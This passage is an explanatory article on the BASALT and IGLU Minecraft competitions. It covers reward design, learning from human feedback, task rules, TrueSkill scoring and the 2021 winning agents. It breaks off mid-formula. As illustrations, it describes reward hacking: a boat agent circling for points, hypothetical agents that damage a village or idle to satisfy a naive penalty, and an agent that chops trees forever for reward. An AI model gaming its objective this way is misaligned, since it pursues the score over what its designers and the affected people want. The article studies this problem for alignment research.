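# BASALT and IGLU: Minecraft competitions on learning tasks without explicit reward functions

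## Why some tasks are hard to write as a score

BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) and IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment) were research competitions in which teams built software agents to act in Minecraft, a video game whose players explore, dig and build in a world made of blocks. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, hosted both in 2021 and 2022. BASALT teams received a paragraph of English describing each task, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. People then watched videos of the finished agents and judged which had done better. IGLU agents received written building instructions and had to produce an arrangement of coloured blocks that they could not see. In both competitions, a person knew what should happen, but during testing the agent had neither a score nor a picture of the result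 to guide it.

This is an unusual way to set a task for a learning agent. The reasons for it lie in how such agents normally learn.

### Reward functions and how they fail

Reinforcement learning, the standard method, trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and a reward function, which is a rule in computer code, gives it a number. Over many attempts, training changes the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the expected sum of these numbers. The designer's purpose enters the process only through the reward function. The usual mathematical description, the Markov decision process, consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and the number of steps. Together these determine which policy is best. *Inverse Reward Design*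 (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that this description leaves open where the reward function comes from. The rules of Go supply one because they determine who has won, but for most other tasks somebody has to invent a number that stands for the goal.

The best-known example of a badly chosen score comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play it. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track,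 it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Circling was the better policy under the boat's reward function. DeepMind (2020) treats this as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it takes a "potential-based" form, in which the agent gains reward for moving toward a state and loses the same amount for moving away, so a full circle adds nothing. The boat's targets instead gave it new reward on every lap.

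The boat's reward function would have been easy to repair, but only after someone had seen it fail. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser of BASALT, described the wider difficulty on the TalkRL podcast. Reinforcement learning treats the reward function as a specification of the right behaviour in every possible circumstance, and no designer has thought through them all.

### A reward as evidence of what the designer wants

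Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward function and tests it on terrain made of grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered, and drives into it. On terrain without lava, a rule that ignores lava and a rule that forbids it lead to the same behaviour, so Alice's choice of reward function is equally good evidence for both. A cautious robot that treats it as evidence would therefore go around the lava.

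The formal version assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true reward the robot is expected to collect in the training environment if it follows the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. In a small grid world, an agent that combined this inference with risk-averse planning avoided the lava, while an agent that took the written reward literally went straight through it. This was a toy demonstration, and its rewards were simple weighted sums of features.

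Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that ordinary training treats a reward function as the single source of truth about a task, when it is only evidence, and possibly flawed. They conclude that designers need other ways to convey what they want. The organisers called tasks fuzzy when people can recognise whether an agent has done them well but cannot easily write the test as code.

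In a related formal model, the assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, *AssistanceZero*, 2025). The function depends on parameters that only the human knows at the start, so the assistant has to choose its actions based on what it has observed so far, including what the human has done. Because the reward is shared, the assistant gains nothing by merely looking successful, and it can gain by watching the human or asking a question. Shah and colleagues illustrate how such an assistant should behave with an example in which Alice tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realising that she will then be unable to pay her rent. An assistant that treats the instruction as evidence about what Alice wants, rather than as the definition of its goal, mentions the rent before buying the necklace.

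### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

In this literature, "learning from human feedback" means training on any information people give about what they want, whether or not they are responding to something the agent did.

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, including what they saw and which keys and mouse movements they used. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to predict what the demonstrator did in the same situation. It needs no reward function and no trial and error, and the BASALT organisers gave every team a behavioural cloning agent as a baseline. On the waterfall task, the baseline learned to go near waterfalls but did not typically create them. Shah and colleagues suggest that this was because placing water made up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions. Behavioural cloning gives that action no more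 weight in training than any other. It also suffers from drift. A small mistake puts the agent in a situation that no demonstrator recorded, where its predictions are poorer, so its mistakes accumulate.

In a comparison, a person watches two videos of behaviour and picks the better one. This requires less of the person, who doesn't need to be able to perform the task, but each answer provides very little information, so the method needs many of them. Researchers commonly use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network used in place of the missing reward function. A correction is more specific, because the person picks out a moment and gives the action that would have been better.

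*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) brings all three under one description by treating each as a choice that the person makes from a set of options, with better options more likely. For two videos A and B and an unknown reward R, the rule is:

P(person picks A) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

If β is zero, the person picks at random. If β is 1 and A is better by one unit of reward, the person picks A about 73 percent of the time. In this model, a demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have done, and a correction is a choice among the possible changes to what the agent did. Different kinds of feedback can then be measured on the same scale, since each changes how probable each possible reward is. The BASALT proposal recommended the formula as a stand-in for a human judge while teams debugged their code. Later work has extended the framework to more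 kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six, including numerical ratings and descriptions.

Training on human comparisons has since become routine outside games. Laidlaw and colleagues describe pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then training on human preferences as the dominant way to make general AI assistants. In 2021 the organisers complained that there was no good common test for such methods on tasks that require a long sequence of actions.

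### Why Atari and Hopper were poor tests

Researchers usually took a benchmark designed for reinforcement learning, hid its reward function, trained the agent on some form of feedback, and then used the reward function to measure the result. This test is easy to run and gives a clear score. Shah and colleagues objected that the environment alone may reveal the goal, and they gave two examples.

The Atari example comes from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), in which agents were trained on 48 Atari games without using the game score. Each agent's only reward was surprise, measured as its error in predicting the results of its actions. With the better of two set-ups, agents collected more points than a randomly acting player in 75 percent of the games. In Breakout, where the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, seeking surprise leads the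 agent to play properly. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, which surprises the agent more, while losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent already predicts well.

The curious agents did worse than random play in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, but in others their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. The BASALT organisers' explanation for the high scores was that a player who fails in an Atari game gets stuck or dies, which ends the episode. But Burda and colleagues had already removed the end-of-episode signal from training, because it can leak information about the true reward, and their agents still avoided dying. Information about the reward evidently leaks in other ways too. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers skilfully lay out their games so that exploring leads the player forward.

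Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling over. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used Hopper to examine a popular way of learning from demonstrations. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same reward, log 2 or about 0.69, at every step whatever it did. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of expert performance, and beat behavioural cloning without having seen a demonstration. An episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls, so a constant reward per step encourages the agent to stay upright, which the benchmark's score also rewards.

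The same always-positive reward fails where speed matters, because the agent stops collecting reward once it finishes the task. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible, an agent trained with this reward completely failed to match the human demonstrators, even with 600 demonstrations to learn from.

The critique is strongest against middling results. A method that reaches expert level on Hopper has probably learned something from its demonstrations, but one that reaches a third of that level may have learned nothing. In his newsletter, Shah also objected that when a hidden reward function exists, researchers use it to tune their method's settings. Nobody could do this in a real application, so researchers may overestimate how well the method works.

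### Why Minecraft, and who ran the competitions

An environment for testing whether an agent has learned a person's goal should allow many goals, so that the agent cannot work out the intended one just by surviving or exploring. Minecraft players build, farm, explore and decorate, and the game does not favour building a waterfall over building an animal pen. Many of these goals are also hard to detect in code. In the TalkRL interview, Shah said he would have no idea how to write a program by hand that detects a waterfall in a rectangle of pixels, though a trained network could learn to. Because Minecraft is popular, experienced players are also easy to hire as demonstrators and judges.

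The IGLU organisers chose Minecraft for other reasons. Its coarse grid of blocks and simple physics make an assistant far cheaper to develop than one for the real world, and tools already existed for recording what players do and for pairing them with agents (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU*). They needed only a building zone of 11 by 11 by 9 cells and blocks in six colours.

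BASALT came out of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) lists seven of the center's members among the organisers, including Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who both later worked on AssistanceZero. They were joined by colleagues at OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Eastern Finland, and by the competition platform AIcrowd. The organisers presented BASALT partly as work on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue their users' objectives. IGLU was based at Microsoft Research, with partners at the University of Amsterdam, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, the Russian institute AIRI, Facebook AI and Amazon's Alexa AI. Its primary goal was to find out how to build interactive agents that learn to solve a task from natural-language instructions.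 Its organisers also hoped to bring together researchers in language and reinforcement learning.

### Two senses of "hidden goal"

In BASALT, human judgement determines what counts as success. The organisers chose four tasks (finding a cave, making a waterfall, penning animals and building a village house) for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. Shah noted that an automatic scorer would defeat the purpose because a team could turn it into a reward function. The difficulty varies by task. Whether an agent is standing in a cave is a matter of fact, but whether a waterfall picture is scenic or a new house matches the style of its village is a matter of judgement. People judged all four tasks in the same way.

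In IGLU, the correct answer is a target structure stored as data. One player, the Architect, knows the target and gives instructions, and another, the Builder, places the blocks. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 training environment, where a Builder agent received +2 whenever its structure came to match the target better and −2 whenever the match got worse. This is an ordinary reward function, and teams could use ordinary reinforcement learning on it. The agent never observed the target, however. At test time it had the dialogue, its view of the world and the blocks already in place, and the organisers kept the test structures from the teams. The main measure in 2022, described in *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022), compared the finished structure with the target block by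 block.

A BASALT rating shows which submitted agents people preferred, so an agent can win without completing the task. An IGLU score measures exactly how far a build is from one particular structure and takes little effort to compute, but a Builder can lose points by following an ambiguous instruction in a way the Architect did not intend.

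## The BASALT competition: tasks, rules and scoring

Teams trained a separate agent for each of BASALT's four tasks, so the agents never had to understand the English descriptions. Team members read the descriptions and had to find a way to convey their meaning through training.

### The four tasks

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reproduces the task descriptions that teams received in 2022. The documentation of MineRL, the software that connects learning agents to Minecraft, lists what each agent carried at the start.

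| Task | Starting place | Starting items in 2022 | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | None | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills | A water bucket, 20 cobblestone blocks, a stone pickaxe, a stone shovel | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | A village | 64 fences, 64 fence gates, a carrot, wheat, wheat seeds | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | A village of any type | 64 each of 28 materials, a stone axe, a stone pickaxe | 12 minutes |

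Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so 12 minutes of house-building means 14,400 actions in a row.

In FindCave, the agent searches for a cave and, once inside, ends the episode by pressing Escape. It may not dig down from the surface, presumably because a hole would be too easy a substitute. The agent decides when to end the episode, so it must recognise a cave as well as reach one.

In MakeWaterfall, the agent must make a "beautiful waterfall" and then take a "scenic picture" of it. The agent has no camera, so the organisers treated its view when it ended the episode as the picture. One bucket of water is enough for a large waterfall in Minecraft, so most of the work is in choosing where to pour it and then finding a good place to stand. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues planned for judges to consider both whether the agent had made a waterfall and how pleasing the picture was.

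The animal pen task has the most conditions. The pen must stand next to a village house and hold at least two animals of one kind and none of any other. Players must be able to go in and out easily through a gate. The agent may kill an animal of the wrong kind that has strayed in, but it must not harm the village.

BuildVillageHouse asks for a new house "in the style of the village", in an appropriate place such as beside the path, again without harming the village. The agent then gives a tour by turning slowly until all the walls and the roof have been in view. The organisers did not require a copy of an existing house and were more interested in slight deviations that kept the style.

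A program with access to the game's data could check some of these conditions, for example by counting the sheep inside a fence.

### Writing "don't harm the village" as code

The clause about harm looks like one of the easier ones, since damage in Minecraft usually means missing blocks. Suppose a programmer takes a copy of the village at the start and writes:

reward = −(number of village blocks that have gone missing)

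The agent can now earn the highest possible reward, zero, by standing still. The programmer therefore adds a bonus of 100 for a finished house. An agent trained on this will knock down up to 99 blocks of somebody else's wall if it needs to do so to finish. Raising the penalty to 1,000 per block stops this, but then the agent will not clear a building site, and according to the task description, builders may need to reshape the ground. So the code has to define which blocks belong to the village, including whether the grass between two houses does.

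Milani and colleagues reproduce three examples of harm that the organisers gave to teams: damaging existing houses or farms, taking animals from existing pens, and attacking villagers. A reward function that protects only houses and farms would miss the last two, because an agent can do both without breaking a protected block. The programmer can add penalties for missing animals and injured villagers, but villagers also get hurt when no player is involved, so the programmer would also need a way to identify who caused each injury. These penalties would still miss a deep pit in the middle of the path or a new house that blocks a neighbour's front door, either of which a person watching the video would notice at once.

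A patient programmer could fix each of these failures and might end up with a decent rule. But programmers can only fix failures that somebody has already imagined or seen, which is the difficulty Shah described with reward functions in general. BASALT's rules also barred teams from using internal game data, such as "what blocks are in a 360 degree radius around me" in AIcrowd's example, so a team's reward function would have had to detect harm from the images on the agent's screen.

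Code can partly check whether a building is "in the style of the village". MineRL's documentation linked to published blueprints of the standard village houses, and code can compare a building with a blueprint block by block. But that comparison would mark down the slight deviations that the organisers wanted to see. There is no similar blueprint for checking whether a building is "beautiful".

### The rules

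Teams could use any method. Shah and colleagues called this a "no-holds-barred" approach, arguing that people who build AI systems in the real world are not restricted in how they do it. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* for 2022 explicitly allowed hard-coded movement and image recognition. The main prohibition was on using information from inside the Minecraft simulator beyond what the official interface provided, in either training or testing. The organisers reasoned that developers of real applications usually have no perfect simulator to query.

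The rules therefore did not require teams to learn from human feedback. Every task counted toward the final score, which the organisers hoped would make a general method more attractive than four separate scripts. But four tasks were few enough for a determined team to script, and hand-written code played a large part in the winning entries of both years.

Each team submitted its trained agents and the code that had trained them. That code could pause to ask people for feedback through an English-language interface that a newcomer could learn to use from at most ten pages of instructions. After the evaluation, the organisers used this code to retrain the leading entries, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. Each team decided how to divide both among the tasks. Contractors gave this feedback over a remote connection. AIcrowd warned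 teams that a program might wait hours for a reply and that contractors might find it hard to play Minecraft well remotely. This favoured methods that ask people to watch and choose over methods that ask them to play.

The organisers used the retrained agents only to detect cheating. For example, a team might have trained its agent with far more computing power than the rules allowed, then submitted different code that appeared to follow the rules. If the retrained agent behaved much worse than the submitted one, the organisers would ask why, and could disqualify the team. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that they found no significant discrepancies in 2021.

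The limits were also meant to keep retraining affordable, stop the team with the largest network and the most feedback from winning by default, and reward methods that used people's time well. They only partly achieved the last aim, because the ten hours covered only live feedback during training. A team could label images or record demonstrations beforehand without it counting. The organisers limited this indirectly through file sizes. In 2021 they removed any file above 30 megabytes before retraining, and in 2022 they limited each team's uploaded data and models to 30 megabytes in total.

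### MineRL Diamond, the contest with a score

BASALT shared a website, software and online community with MineRL Diamond, an older Minecraft competition that started in 2019. The task in MineRL Diamond was to obtain a diamond, starting in a random place with no items. A player has to chop wood, make tools from it, mine stone and then iron, and make better tools at each stage before mining a diamond.

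Code can detect each of these stages, because an item is either in the player's inventory or not. MineRL's *General Information* gives the full reward function: 1 for the first log, 2 for planks, 4 for sticks, and so on up to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. An agent that completes every stage earns 1,571 in total. It earns the reward for each item only once. MineRL also offered a training version that gives the reward every time the agent obtains an item, so 1,024 logs earn as much as one diamond. An agent trained on that version could score well by chopping trees for ever, like the boat that circled for targets. The competition evaluated agents only on the version that rewards each item once.

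MineRL Diamond was about learning efficiently, with fixed amounts of computing power and practice in the game and a fixed set of human demonstrations. Its organisers did not let teams build their own knowledge of Minecraft into the agent, whereas BASALT teams could use as much of that knowledge as they liked, along with any kind of human feedback that contractors could supply.

| | MineRL Diamond | BASALT |
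|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain a diamond | Four tasks described in English |
| Measure of success | Reward function | Human judges comparing videos |
| What the contest emphasised | Learning from little practice in the game | Solving the task with little human feedback |
| Methods | Restricted, to keep out knowledge of the game | Any, without access to the simulator's internal data |
| Human data | A fixed set of demonstrations | Any feedback that contractors could give |

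Strict rules take work to enforce. Milani and colleagues mention the effort of checking compliance in the Diamond contests and repeatedly explaining which methods were allowed. BASALT's organisers received very few questions about their rules in 2021. They attributed this to human judging, under which any method of solving the task counts as progress. That is true if the only aim is a good waterfall, but the organisers also wanted to encourage research on learning from human feedback, and a scripted waterfall contributes little to that. In 2022 they addressed this by awarding separate research prizes and leaving the rules open.

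### What changed in 2022

The four tasks stayed the same in 2022, but agents had to use the same keys and mouse movements as a person. In 2021, an agent saw the game as an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chose from a simplified list of actions, which included a single command to take the water bucket in hand. It ended the episode by throwing a snowball. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* gives the example of crafting, which in 2022 required the agent to open the inventory screen and move items with the mouse. This made the house harder to build, because the 2022 agents started with logs and had to make parts such as the planks, doors and stairs that the 2021 agents were given.

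The organisers also gave every team VPT, an OpenAI model that had already learned from Minecraft videos to act with keyboard and mouse. It did not count toward the 30-megabyte limit, and the new baseline was a VPT model trained further by behavioural cloning on demonstrations of the four tasks. Teams received more than 600 hours of those demonstrations, compared with 40 to 80 recordings per task the year before. An agent built on VPT could walk around and explore from the start, so teams now had to work out how to steer a capable model toward a particular goal. The organisers added "Fine-Tuning from Human Feedback" to the competition's title to reflect this change.

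A separate introductory track did have a reward function. Agents had to make a diamond shovel, earning rewards for reaching each new stage, as in MineRL Diamond, and 2,048 more for the shovel itself. The final score was the best result from 20 attempts, which was generous because one of the VPT models already found a diamond in 20 percent of its attempts. At that rate, it would have about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of finding at least one in 20 attempts. The organisers wanted the track to teach newcomers how to use the software and submit an agent, and its results did not affect the main competition.

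### From videos to ratings

The main scoring began with videos of each submitted agent, which the organisers ran in several worlds. They generated each world from a fixed number, called a seed, so that every agent faced the same landscapes. In 2022 they used ten evaluation seeds. Teams did not train on the evaluation worlds, but the organisers generated them in the same way as the training worlds.

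In 2021, agents worked from small images but the judges needed a clear picture, so the organisers ran the game at a higher resolution and shrank each frame before passing it to the agent. The shrunken frames differed slightly from the ones most agents had trained on, in ways a person could not see but that might affect a neural network. AIcrowd told teams on its page that this probably would not matter much, and that they could train on the shrunken frames to be safe, though this would take two to three times as long.

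A judge then read the task description, watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world, and chose the better one or called a draw. The organisers called this a match. Counting wins would have favoured agents that happened to meet weak opponents, so they used TrueSkill, which accounts for the opponent's strength. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes the system, which they developed at Microsoft to rate players on the Xbox Live gaming service.

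TrueSkill treats each competitor as having a skill s that nobody can observe directly. The competitor's performance in a single match varies around s, following a bell curve with standard deviation β. The better performance wins, and two performances that lie close enough together count as a draw. Leaving draws aside, the chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (√2 × β))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. This probability is 50 percent when the two skills are equal and about 76 percent when one exceeds the other by β.

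Since the real skill is unknown, the system stores an estimate of it with two parts, a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. Players on Xbox Live start with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, or about 8.3, and β is half of that. After each match, Bayes' rule combines the old estimate with the new result. The winner's mean goes up:

new μ = μ + (σ² / c) × v(t)

Here c combines the uncertainty about both players with the natural variation in their performance (c² = 2β² + σ² of the winner + σ² of the loser), and t is the winner's mean minus the loser's mean, divided by c. The loser's mean falls by the same formula, using the loser's σ. Without draws, v(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t divided by Φ(t), so v(t) is small when a strong favourite wins and large when an outsider does. If the two means are 2c apart, a win for the outsider moves the ratings about 43 times as far as a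 win for the favourite.

Two new players on the Xbox Live settings both start at 25. If one beats the other, the winner moves to about 29.2 and the loser to 20.8, and the uncertainty about each falls from 8.3 to 7.2. A draw pulls two unequal ratings toward each other. According to Microsoft Research, the margin of victory makes no difference, so a BASALT judge who found one waterfall slightly better supplied the same information as one who found it vastly better.

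The organisers rated the agents separately on each task because they expected a team's agents to be much better at some tasks than others. They collected comparisons until the ranking was reasonably stable, which took thousands of comparisons in 2021. The remaining uncertainty for a single entry was typically around 0.7 points.

### From ratings to a final score

The last step was to combine four ratings into one number. The proposal called for a standard method: take an agent's rating x on a task, subtract the average rating μ of all entries on that task, and divide by their standard deviation σ. These symbols now describe the spread of ratings across entries, not the uncertainty about one agent. The method keeps a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the total, but it goes wrong when all the agents are about equally good or bad. The organisers therefore added a floor of 1:

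x' = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

If three agents have ratings of 25.2, 25.0 and 24.8 on a task, the average is 25.0 and the standard deviation is 0.163. Without the floor, their scores are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, which look like a clear ranking. With the floor, they are +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The smaller scores better reflect how close the agents are, since a rating gap of 0.2 is well within an uncertainty of 0.7.

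A second task shows the effect on the final score. Suppose agent C, which narrowly came last on the first task, easily wins the second.

| Agent | Rating, task 1 | Rating, task 2 | Average score without the floor | Average score with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.2 | 22 | 0 | −0.51 |
| B | 25.0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 24.8 | 28 | 0 | +0.51 |

Without the floor, all three tie, because A's 0.4-point lead over C on one task cancels C's 6-point lead on the other.

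The organisers needed this protection in the first year. On BuildVillageHouse, the normalised scores of the 11 entries that Shah and colleagues list for 2021, including the baseline, ranged only from −0.12 to +0.18. Dividing by the actual standard deviation would have turned the +0.18 into about +2, a large reward for a probably meaningless difference.

The average over the four tasks decided the ranking. Because of the floor, a task on which nobody makes progress hardly counts, so a small but real advance on the hardest task would have added very little to a team's score.

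### What human judging can and cannot settle

Shah and colleagues called human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" for tasks like these, and they answered four objections to it in advance.

One concern was replicability. Different judges may give different answers about the same videos, so repeating the evaluation would not produce identical numbers. The organisers replied that the videos are replicable to the extent that the teams' training is, and that a second round of judging should still give similar results. The 2021 results partly support this. The top three teams were well ahead of the rest, but so close together that the organisers thought a second evaluation might have put them in a different order.

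Judges might also be biased, overlooking things the organisers cared about or giving weight to things that hardly mattered. The organisers did not see this as a major problem for a competition, because teams should be trying to satisfy the judges, not the organisers. They planned a public leaderboard, open to comparisons from anyone, partly so that teams could learn what judges liked. They accepted that in a real application someone would have to check that the judges' opinions matched real value.

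This reply makes the contest fair, but it also limits what a high rating means. Judges saw a short video, so an agent that damaged the village out of view might lose nothing for it, and an agent with an attractive final picture might be rated higher than its waterfall deserved. The ratings measure how well teams satisfied people who had read a one-paragraph task description and watched a recording, which is close to what the description's author wanted but not the same.

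A team cannot tell from a low score what went wrong, so the organisers planned to partly address this by asking judges extra questions about each agent's behaviour. They also planned to reduce the noise in individual judgements by showing judges calibration examples first and collecting many matches.

No remedy of this kind makes scores comparable across years. TrueSkill's predictions depend only on differences in skill, so adding five points to every agent's rating would not change them, and the normalisation then measures each agent against the average of its own field. For example, an agent rated 2 points above both of its rivals has a normalised score of +1.33. If both rivals improve by 4 points over the next year while the agent stays the same, its score falls to −1.33. A team that scored 0.7 in 2022 may therefore have built a much better agent than a team that scored 0.7 in 2021, or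 a worse one, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

Entering the same agent in both years would have linked the two scales, but the change of controls made this impractical, and the baseline changed too. In 2022 the organisers added some fixed reference points by having two people play the same ten worlds and rating their videos, and those of an agent that acted at random, alongside the other agents' videos. They also defined human-level performance independently of the other entries, as judges preferring the agent's video to a human demonstration at least half of the time.

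## Which BASALT agents won, and how

After two years of BASALT, no agent had matched the human players, according to *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), the paper with which the organisers released the competition's recordings and judgements. Each year's winning agents relied heavily on task knowledge that their designers had coded by hand.

### The 2021 leaderboard

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. Shah and colleagues list their scores, normalised so that zero is the average of the eleven entries.

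| Team | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | −0.17 | −0.60 | 0.18 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
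| UEF | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.49 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| chrischongtt | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Granite | −0.41 | 0.10 | −0.61 | −1.12 | 0.00 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.79 | −0.05 |

KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on MakeWaterfall. It averaged about −0.05 on the other three tasks, where the baseline averaged −0.14. Without MakeWaterfall, it would have come fourth, behind obsidian (0.74), NotYourRL (0.69) and mina (0.30).

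The order of the top three is also uncertain. KAIROS finished only 0.12 ahead of NotYourRL, and each rating has an error of about 0.7. If the errors are independent, the error on an average of four tasks is at most 0.35. Each of the three did best on a different task, which Shah and colleagues took as a sign that the tasks tested different abilities.

No entry made progress on the house-building task, and all of them scored about the same. The organisers had expected this task to be the hardest and FindCave the easiest, but even the best FindCave agents succeeded far less often than people.

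### KAIROS: scripted stages and an image classifier

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the KAIROS agent. The team first tried to learn the tasks from start to finish. Behavioural cloning produced weak agents from the 40 to 80 recordings available for each task. Adversarial imitation, which trains an agent against a discriminator network, was too slow for the competition's four days of computing.

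They therefore built a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed list of stages and moves to the next when a condition is met. Three components supplied what it needed.

The first was an image classifier. Team members labeled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations, using twelve labels such as "inside cave", "at the top" (of a mountain), "has animals" and "has open space", or "none". More than half of the labels were "none", and only 1.3 percent were "inside cave", so the team sampled rare labels more often during training. Where possible, labels were used for more than one task. For example, both the pen and the house need open space.

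The agent also had to know its position, which the rules did not let it read from the game. The team's program estimated the position by adding up the agent's movements. A walking player covers 4.317 metres a second, so the program added about 0.216 metres for each frame of walking, in the direction the agent was facing. It marked animals, water and caves on the resulting map. The program could not reliably detect when the agent was stuck, so an agent that pushed against a wall for three seconds would appear on the map about 13 metres from its true position.

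The third component was a navigation policy, a network trained by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations after the team had removed every action except movement. It moved the agent around until the classifier detected something useful.

For the waterfall, the stages were:

1. Walk through the mountains with the navigation policy until the classifier labels the view as a mountaintop.
2. Place extra blocks to gain height.
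3. Look down, take the bucket in hand and pour.
4. Walk forward, away from the water.
5. Turn around and throw a snowball, which ended the episode and took the "picture".

Once the classifier detected open ground, the agent built the animal pen by replaying a human demonstrator's recorded actions. It then walked to the nearest animal on its map, held out food, led the animals back, left the pen and turned around to finish. It also built the house by replaying a human's actions. If the classifier detected at any point that the agent was in water, another script took over to get it out.

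KAIROS tested its design with 268 comparisons by seven people. The competing agents were the full system, a version whose learned navigation the team had replaced with random movement, plain behavioural cloning, and the human demonstrations. Goecks and colleagues report these TrueSkill ratings for the question of which agent did the task best:

| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | All tasks |
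|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24.32 | 15.16 | 21.87 | 19.83 | 20.30 |
| KAIROS with random movement | 24.29 | 23.16 | 23.56 | 25.81 | 24.21 |
| KAIROS, full system | 25.14 | 26.53 | 26.49 | 23.81 | 25.49 |
| Human demonstrations | 32.90 | 24.39 | 33.89 | 39.05 | 32.56 |

The full system beat behavioural cloning by about five points overall, with uncertainties of 1.4 and 1.8 on the two ratings. It was only 1.3 points ahead of the version that moved at random, which is within the uncertainty, and it scored lower than that version on the house task. Goecks and colleagues call the random-movement agent "engineered", but it kept the trained image classifier. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of learned navigation, and the seven judges detected little. Behavioural cloning used neither the classifier nor the scripts, and no agent had the scripts without the classifier,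 so their separate contributions are unknown.

Judges also preferred KAIROS's waterfalls to those made by human players in 70 percent of direct comparisons. Goecks and colleagues explain that the human players were not always able or willing to do the task as described. A script that always climbs, pours the water, steps back and turns around will at least finish the task, and that was often enough for judges to prefer it.

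### obsidian: one learning method for every task

obsidian finished 0.06 behind KAIROS without labelling any images or writing any stages. The team trained on the organisers' demonstrations with IQ-Learn, a method that Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, had just published.

IQ-Learn centres on a Q-function, written Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. Garg and colleagues use a "soft" version that also gives a bonus for keeping choices varied. The agent picks each action with probability

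π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. If there are two actions, with values of 2 and 0, the agent picks the first 88 percent of the time. This is the same rule that models how people choose between two videos, with β set to 1.

A Q-function also implies a reward for each step. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), and the reward is what remains of Q after subtracting the value of the state where the agent ends up:

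r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × V(s′)

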